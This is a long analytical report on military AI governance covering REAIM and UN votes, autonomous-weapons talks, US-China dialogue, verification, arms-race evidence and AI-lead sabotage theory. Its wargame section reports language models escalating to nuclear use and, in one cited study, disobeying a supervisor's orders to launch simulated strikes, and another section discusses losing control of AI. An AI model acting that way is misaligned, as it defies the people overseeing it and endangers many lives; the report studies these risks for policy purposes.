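At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. In the text (REAIM, 2026), signatories called for steps to put the earlier summits' principles into practice. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", an exception that lets defence ministries withhold anything they want to keep secret.

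RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, pointed out that the A Coruña declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported, and doubted there would be a fourth summit. The list of supporters in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish foreign ministry, 2026) later grew to 45 countries, including three with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which uses more military AI in combat than almost any other country. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing. Their governments fear a Russian attack and depend heavily on American protection, and either could make them reluctant to sign.

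### Votes at the UN

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. The United States voted for it. A year later it voted against the follow-up, and Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States and Russia also opposed a new resolution on AI in nuclear command. The change of government in Washington is the most likely reason for the US reversal.

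The UN General Assembly's nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), concerns the radars, computers and radio links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems until countries give up nuclear weapons altogether. According to the United Nations record, nine countries voted against it. Six of them have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), and the other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favour, as RSIS noted.

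Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to using nuclear weapons, so their votes look inconsistent. One difference is that the Assembly asked for human oversight of whole systems, including sensors whose software may already filter data before anyone sees it. The three governments had promised human involvement only at critical steps, and they decide which steps those are. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, called the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

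### Geneva, November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. By the end of 2025 the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally defined an autonomous weapon in its *Rolling text* (2025) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Like the American directive, this definition leaves out software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

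A clear majority at the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows the level of general support for action, and the campaign also counted 98 states that favoured binding rules or were open to them. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

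Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International and favours a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Late on Friday the majority began making concessions to Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the experts' task in the draft was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head was said to have no instructions allowing him to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

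The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will then decide whether to recommend a binding one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. The mandate is progress because the experts must now produce a text by a deadline, but Russia and the United States kept their veto, and nothing in the mandate gives them a reason to drop their objections by 2028.

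Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Canada did this with landmines in 1997, after talks in the same convention had produced only partial limits. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the countries least likely to build them, but it could still make the weapons harder to sell, since most buyers would be members.

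### Washington and Beijing, step by step

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed in a statement "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They set up no follow-up procedure, and a planned second round of talks never took place after President Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

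Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 and adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" has a much looser meaning here than in nuclear strategy, because it describes the whole relationship, including trade. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang described the meeting as one step in a gradual lowering of tension and questioned how long Washington's pragmatism would last.

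Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Beijing that the United States and China would draw up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan's analysts noted that this moved the dialogue away from military competition and towards a threat both countries share. That made agreement easier, because neither military had to give anything up.

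In September Xi visited Washington. The official American summary announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The official Chinese summary said that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026) quotes both in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also gave a narrower version, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The narrower version is more plausible, because American ships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without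 a separate decision for each shot, and neither navy is likely to give up such weapons.

Bessent's account, given in a television interview, went further than the September readouts. The parts of the readouts that Lonergan quotes include a general Chinese statement on human control but nothing on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. It is unclear what counts as a major action, or whether an officer is still "involved" when software carries out a plan the officer approved days earlier.

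### Confidence-building, not arms control

Erica Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2023 study of cyber escalation, argued two weeks before Shenzhen that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control. She argued that they do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and that nobody can verify or enforce them. On this view, criticising the incident channel for failing to slow the race is a mistake, because the channel is meant only to prevent misunderstandings.

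The channel would still count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broad definition. But Lonergan's narrower term is useful here, because governments cannot use it to present a telephone line as a limit on weapons.

The best model for such a measure is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before the missile agreements. During the 1960s their ships and aircraft had followed and harassed one another around the world. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers twice scraped the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either side could have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

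The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. It told captains how to behave when they met:

- Ships watching another fleet had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
- Ships had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do.
- Each navy had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that endangered shipping.
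- Officers from both navies met every year to go through the incidents.

Serious incidents became less frequent but did not stop. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean. Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers, which violated at least the spirit of the agreement, but the two fleets never exchanged fire. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two armed forces stopped.

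The agreement worked largely because a captain could see a violation without inspecting a ship or guessing at the other side's intentions. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version for autonomous machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could, for instance, require unmanned ships to carry a distinctive light, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, and signal that nobody is aboard. A patrol could check compliance with binoculars and radar.

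An incident channel for AI in general is harder to design, because governments first have to decide what counts as an incident. It could be a drone straying across a border, an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's network, or the theft of a model. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have published a definition.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The PLA turned down contacts again in late 2024. Soviet admirals generally kept the yearly naval meetings separate from other disputes, but Chinese leaders have so far been less willing to do the same with military contacts.

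### What could anyone check?

Arms control verification has mostly depended on physical objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty used a sensor that distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones by the neutrons their warheads emitted. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

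Software also has no silo or launcher that a satellite could photograph, and a finished model is easy to copy. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

A ban on an AI model is harder to enforce than a limit on missiles, because one hidden copy is enough to give a country everything the ban was meant to take away. If inspectors found 90 per cent of what was hidden, a country that hid 100 missiles would keep ten, which would hardly matter against a rival with 1,000. A country that hid 100 copies of a banned model would also keep ten, and the ban would have failed. Inspectors would have to find every copy, and could never be sure that they had.

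Limits on how forces use AI are easier to check, but they can be checked only in part. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed one method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A force records each attack, including which operator approved it and what the operator saw. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record, and deposits the code with an international body. If another government later complains, the force hands over that one record, keeping everything else secret, and inspectors confirm that it matches the code.

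The method would detect records that a government rewrote after a scandal, but not records it invented from the start. It also cannot show whether an officer considered each target or approved sixty an hour without thinking. It would still make cheating laborious, because every false record would have to match radar tracks, radio traffic and wreckage that other countries might hold.

Rivals cannot verify the promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control, because no president will let them watch how those decisions are made. Verification matters less for this promise than for other limits on military AI, because a government that let software launch by mistake would itself suffer the retaliation. Each side therefore has good reason to keep the promise even if the other does not.

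### Is it worth talking during a race?

Supporters of talks point out that racing rivals still want to avoid accidents. The navies made their agreement while both countries were adding warheads quickly. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that fast Russian and Chinese progress made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and see confidence-building measures as the nearer option. Such talks also give officials draft texts and contacts to use when an accident makes governments willing to accept more.

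China's interest in international limits may be growing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's forum that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, had made Beijing worry about its networks. She thinks this gives China a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, although it will keep developing AI agents quickly.

Sceptics can answer with the record since 2023. The United States left the REAIM process as the texts became more concrete, China left earlier, and in Geneva two countries reduced a majority's proposal to a promise of more talks. Bessent has said Washington can discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", which suggests it sees talks as a benefit of winning the race rather than a way to slow it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced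 chips. Talks can also do harm if they persuade the public that somebody has dealt with the problem.

An incident channel can be useful even though the sceptics are right that these measures will not slow the race. Its value depends on what governments send through it. Suppose a Chinese AI agent damages an American port's computers, and Washington thinks it equally likely that this was an accident or an attack. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. An honest government would always say so, but a guilty one might say so eight times in ten, so the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to about 56 per cent. Suppose Beijing also shuts the agent down and hands over its logs, which an honest government would do nine times in ten and a guilty one could fake convincingly only one time in ten. That evidence alone would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The two governments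 would have to agree in peacetime on which logs to keep and who may see them, because they will not have time to do so during a crisis.

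## Arms-race evidence: whether build-ups lead to war and whether an AI lead can last

Governments are building up their military AI while discussing limits on it, so it matters whether build-ups usually prevent wars or lead to them. Political scientists have tested both possibilities against two centuries of disputes, and their results depend heavily on how they counted.

### Do build-ups lead to war?

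In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 disputes between major powers in which at least one side threatened or used force. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent). Wallace discussed what this result implied for the SALT II missile treaty, which Washington and Moscow were then finishing.

Two of Wallace's coding decisions produced much of that gap. He measured an arms race by multiplying the two sides' rates of growth in military spending. Two countries that each raise spending by 10 per cent score 100, but so does a pair in which one raises it by 50 per cent and the other by 2 per cent. The index could therefore count a one-sided build-up as a race. He also split large wars into pairs of countries, so a war between three allies and two enemies became six cases. Most of his war cases came from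 the two world wars.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted each war once and treated a build-up as mutual only if both sides had raised military spending by about 8 per cent a year for three years. Of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, 3 became wars, against 10 of the 74 others. These counts fit his published percentages, in which 25 per cent of disputes after a mutual build-up became wars and 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. The gap between 25 and 14 per cent is weak evidence that build-ups lead to war, because if they made no difference, chance would place three or more of the 13 wars after them about one time in four.

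Other thresholds gave different results. Using the same disputes, Mike Horn found that up to 9 of 15 six-year races and 6 of 13 twelve-year races ended in war, according to a 1989 review by James Morrow that *Literature Review* (2011) reproduces.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying Diehl's and Horn's measures to several lists of disputes. The link between build-ups and war was positive and statistically significant every time, and it held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. She also found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had coded as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. The last row of the table shows one of her tests.

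| Study | Disputes after a mutual build-up that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample (1997), one test | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three began with disputes, so none could test deterrence properly, because a build-up that frightened both sides out of having any dispute would not appear in the data. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. The races did not deter, as rivals who raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals who did not.

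That still leaves open whether the racing caused the wars. Bitter rivals are more likely both to race and to fight, a problem that Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl took up in 2011. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 disputes are between bitter rivals, who race before half of them and go to war in 30 per cent, whether or not they raced. In the other 800 disputes, the countries race before 5 per cent and go to war in 5 per cent, again regardless of racing. Then 32 of the 140 disputes after a race become wars (23 per cent), against 68 of the other 860 (8 per cent). In this example, rivalry alone produces a pattern close to Sample's result, although no race caused a war.

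Gibler and his co-authors controlled statistically for hostility between the rivals, and the link between build-ups and war remained. But they could only control for hostility recorded in the data, and much of what makes two governments hostile to each other is not recorded.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) provide the best recent evidence for superiority in *Military Spending and War*, a study of 161 countries over 75 years. They found that higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 per cent increase was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, or roughly half a percentage point, since countries in the data were in conflict about 26 per cent of the time. Most of those conflicts were civil wars, and they found no significant effect on direct fighting between two states. Joint spending seemed to reduce the risk only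 when they included indirect conflict, such as arming a rival's enemies. They also measured ordinary changes in budgets, whereas the arms-race studies looked for fast growth on both sides.

In their data, extra spending was associated with less conflict for democracies and slightly more for autocracies, probably because autocracies more often arm to attack. A government's aims therefore seem to matter more than its budget, as Jervis argued.

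Most wars begin without an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, the British scientist who first modelled arms races mathematically, noted that historians mentioned an arms race in only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. An arms race between rivals is a warning sign, but a country that avoids one can still be attacked.

### Is military AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast in response to each other. At the time, by one estimate, AI research took less than 1 per cent of the American defence budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and civilian companies develop it mostly for civilian customers. Scharre still warned that believing in a race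 could lead rivals to skimp on testing and field unsafe systems.

An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, also questions whether "race" is the right word. It argues that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that nobody agrees on what to measure, so an author could choose numbers to support almost any story about who is ahead. The first objection is weaker than it was in 2021, because the Pentagon now puts those companies' models on its networks within weeks of their release.

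American spending on autonomous machines has also changed a great deal since Scharre wrote. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The 2027 request also included $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone weapons and related systems, for a total of about $75 billion.

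Headlines focused on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones with their manufacturers. Its budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The increase is misleading because, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, the request gathers unmanned programmes from across the department under one office. The fourfold rise from $13.4 billion is a fairer comparison, although the two years' categories do not match exactly.

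Congress has not agreed to spend this money. Only $1 billion of the office's $54.6 billion was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The rest appears to depend on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. In November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time to pass such a bill (Beinart, 2026, in *Coons*).

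The Senate's defence bill moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. That sum must cover many programmes, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, so the request for autonomous systems is unlikely to be funded in full. But the committee listed drones among the areas that needed more money in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and complained that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve enough.

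China publishes no figure for military AI. In 2021 CSET estimated from procurement records that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on it, which by some counts was roughly what the Pentagon was spending then. That estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts. Nobody can say whether Chinese spending has also quadrupled, so half the evidence for an arms race is missing.

It is also unclear what the Americans are responding to. A general explaining the request to reporters gave the drone fighting in Ukraine as his example. Armed forces that draw lessons from the same war can all build up quickly without reacting to one another, though their neighbours will find the build-up just as alarming.

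The United States therefore seems to have begun one side of an arms race in autonomous weapons, while the race in AI models is still mainly commercial. Richardson would have found the speed of the change worrying, because he thought races became dangerous when the growth in arms was itself accelerating.

### How long a lead lasts

Hegseth's strategy assumes that the United States can turn its lead in AI models into a lasting military one. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, shares that aim but cites figures that make it look difficult to achieve. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent by 2026. Arena records which answers people prefer, so it may understate a gap on long and difficult tasks. Many Chinese companies also publish their models'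 weights, so any armed force can download a model close to the best.

Elbaum blames much of the narrowing on distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a better one, using only the better model's answers to a large number of questions. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 teaching a small Meta model to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. Meta had already paid to train the model they started from, so the experiment shows that imitation is cheap, but not that building a leading model is cheap. Distillation helps a rival stay close behind the leader, but it cannot by itself put the rival ahead.

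A short lead in models may still become a longer lead in the field. Suppose a rival matches a new American model after 6 months. If American forces take 12 months to turn a model into a working military system and the rival takes 24, the American lead in the field is 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months. If the rival takes only 6 months, the lead is zero. This would justify Hegseth's emphasis on quick adoption, and also Beijing's, since China could cancel an American lead by adopting faster, even without better models.

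Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place staff inside the AI companies and to use important new models before the public gets them. Holding back public release would extend the lead by the length of the delay, unless someone stole the model first. The companies would also lose sales, and a few months of exclusive use would matter in a war only if the war happened during those months.

### What a lead could win

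The value of an AI lead depends on which kinds of fighting AI improves. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) examined quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace. They advised the American military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

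This advice does not obviously favour the country with the best models. Mass favours the country that can make the most machines, and China makes most of the world's small drones. Deception and cyber resilience mainly help a country survive an attack, which should make striking first less attractive.

The case for mass comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled combat during the First World War. ScienceBlog describes an example from the RAND report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. In Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If the 950 cheap drones met 300 better ones, the better drones would need to be about ten times as effective to win, because 950² is about ten times 300². If they were five times as effective, the cheap force would destroy all 300 and have about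 670 drones left.

The square law assumes that every drone can fire at any enemy and that none wastes a shot on a target another has already hit. If the drones instead fight one against one, strength is quality multiplied by number, so the 300 better drones would count as 1,500 and beat the 950. AI software that shares out targets across a swarm moves a battle closer to the square law. To benefit, a force needs many machines and good coordination, but probably not the world's best AI model.

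### Could AI expose submarines and mobile missiles?

A lead would be far more dangerous if it let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before they could be used to retaliate. Some strategists fear that AI could find missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles, or create a missile defence that stops every missile.

Mobile missiles survive because an attacker's information is always slightly old. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead lands 30 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover the circle. A hundred launchers would take 4,400, far more than the 1,550 that New START allowed each side to deploy. If software searched satellite images continuously and sent the warhead a fresh position ten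 minutes before it landed, the circle would shrink to a ninth of its size. About five warheads would then be enough for each launcher, or 500 for all hundred.

Most present warheads cannot change course that late, and the defender can use decoys. If every launcher travels with nine decoys that the software cannot tell from the real one, the attacker again needs ten times as many warheads. The defender can also hide launchers in tunnels or jam the satellites. Decoys cost much less than missiles, so hiding seems to have the advantage, which fits the RAND advice on deception. That could change if AI became good enough to recognise decoys.

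Submarines are harder to find, and an attacker has to sink all of them. If a country has ten at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. One American submarine carries roughly 90 warheads, so the attacker would be accepting a 65 per cent chance of leaving its enemy able to destroy dozens of its cities. A country with only two at sea is much more vulnerable, because the attacker would have an 81 per cent chance of sinking both. China is closer to that position than the United States is. These figures assume that each search succeeds or fails independently. A new way of detecting submarines might work against every one of the same type, in which case having ten would be little safer than having two.

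Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat disarming strikes even if the attacker has superintelligence. His view fits the arithmetic fairly well for large arsenals. But Rendall and colleagues add that fear of such a strike, even if mistaken, could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A Chinese planner cannot test American submarine-hunting software, so the safe assumption is that it works, which is a reason to build more warheads and launch sooner.

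### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers the best-known theory of what would happen if one country tried for a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and the threat of sabotage to discourage governments from trying. They named this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres.

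Their theory requires a lead to be worth stopping. They fear that self-improving AI could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Critics reply that rivals could steal the advantage or, as Fearon argues, counter it. This dispute matters less than it seems, because governments act on what they believe. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a rival that believes him has a motive for sabotage.

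Rivals must also notice a bid for AI superiority in time to respond. Satellites can detect the construction of a large data centre, and spies can report on what happens inside. But the decisive step might be a better training method that uses existing chips, which outsiders would struggle to tell from ordinary commercial progress. A threat to bomb data centres would also encourage governments to hide them.

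The sabotage also has to work. Iran, for example, went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet cyberattack. AI developers save copies of a model as it trains, so ruining a run that saves daily would set them back by at most a day's work plus the time needed for repairs. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay but would probably mean striking many sites at once. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks alone could cause enough delay.

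Willingness is the weakest part of the theory. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

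Even rivals able and willing to sabotage the leader's AI projects would deter the leader only if it knew which step would provoke them. In nuclear deterrence that step is a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. No government has said how capable a rival's model would have to be, or how fast it would have to improve, before the government would attack a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognised this problem and urged governments to make the escalation ladder clear and to build data centres away from cities. Without that clarity, sabotage seems more likely to cause a war than to prevent one.

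The theory is more useful as a warning. A government that announces a plan for an "enduring advantage" gives its rivals a reason to interfere early, while it is still easy. Rivals could turn to theft, model distillation and intrusions into power networks long before they consider a missile strike.

### Races that nobody wins

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of racing to build AI: a rival could overtake the racer, the race could start a war, and the developers could lose control of what they build. The American lead in nuclear weapons did not last, but that arms race did not carry the third risk, because nuclear weapons could not pursue goals of their own.

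An example with invented numbers illustrates when racing would be better for Washington than a careful pace. An American win is worth +1, a Chinese win −1, and a loss of control −L to both. Suppose that at a careful pace the risk of losing control is 5 per cent, and each side has an even chance of winning if control is kept. The expected result for Washington is −0.05L. Suppose that racing raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent if control is kept, but that skipping precautions raises the risk of losing control to 15 per cent. The expected result is 0.85 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.15L, or 0.34 − 0.15L. Racing is better only if L is below 3.4, meaning that losing control would be less than 3.4 times as bad as China winning.

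If China also races, the chances return to even and both sides face the higher risk, at −0.15L each. That is worse for both than the careful pace, whatever L is. Rendall and his co-authors argue that Washington should therefore avoid starting a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety on its own and with others.

Advocates of racing can answer that China may be racing in secret, and that a careful America would then lose. For the calculation to support them, they need to establish that Chinese restraint is false or that the risk of losing control is small. Rendall and his co-authors cannot prove the reverse. Their evidence on China is a judgement about its present behaviour, and the PLA's purchases show that China wants military AI even if it is not seeking superintelligence.

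### Smaller wars as accelerants

Research on AI and war concentrates on the United States and China fighting each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think this neglects civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They note that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

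They calculate the risk of a great-power war growing out of smaller wars by multiplying the number of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that escalate, and the share of those that officials fail to calm. In an invented example, there are 60 smaller wars, great powers back opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, 5 per cent of those escalate, and officials fail to calm 5 per cent of those. The risk is 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent. If officials' success rate fell from 95 to 90 per cent, the risk would double to 3 per cent.

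No proxy war became a direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War, but Kempkey and colleagues think the risk was high throughout and that governments managed it, sometimes only barely. Leaders usually had hours to decide, could talk to each other, and could disown what a client did. AI could remove some of these protections. A patron whose software chooses a client's targets will find it harder to deny responsibility, and fake videos could mislead both governments while they try to talk.

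Smaller wars also speed up the competition, because armies use them to test AI and others copy what works. American officials, for example, justified the drone request by pointing to Ukraine. A war that starts for local reasons can therefore accelerate a build-up between countries that are not fighting in it, whereas Wallace and his critics studied whether build-ups lead to war.

Kempkey and her co-authors acknowledge that they estimate only whether a risk rises or falls, not by how much, and that some of their causes overlap, so adding them up could count the same danger twice. They did not estimate the risk of a direct great-power war, so they cannot compare it with the risk of smaller wars. They make a good case for paying more attention to smaller wars, but the Cold War record suggests that governments can contain such wars when they have time to talk.

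## Escalation evidence: wargames, experiments and wars fought with AI

AI could make a crisis worse in three ways. Software might choose or recommend harsher moves than a person would. People might accept its advice when they should question it. Events might move too quickly for anyone to check anything. Researchers have studied harsh moves mainly by having language models play wargames, and misplaced trust mainly through experiments with people. The evidence on speed comes from a RAND wargame and from real wars, above all the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

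### Language models in command

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models play national leaders. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even in a scenario that began peacefully. Peaceful actions still outnumbered violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

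In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had models simulate the same teams. People and models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference, which suggests that it was not really simulating those people.

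Newer models did not clearly behave better. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

The experiment that drew the most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which appeared in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one player used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the games, and at least one threatened the enemy's cities in 16. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter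 of the time.

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne found that the two sides exchanged nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and that at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent. The press release left out the second, more alarming finding.

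### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Each option had a hidden value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. After every turn, the side that had chosen the higher-valued option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side won outright when its lead reached five points. A player who made a concession therefore lost territory to an opponent who held its position, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising.

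Another rule gave players a reason to use a small nuclear weapon. A threat against cities scored 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon in the game, and 850 after that. The models could not see these values, but they saw how the territory changed after each turn. Nuclear combat also wore down both armies, which was a drawback of escalation, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, each leader learned that the side striking first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the leader of a threatened regime read that "all options must be considered". In scenarios with a deadline, the side holding more territory at the end won everything.

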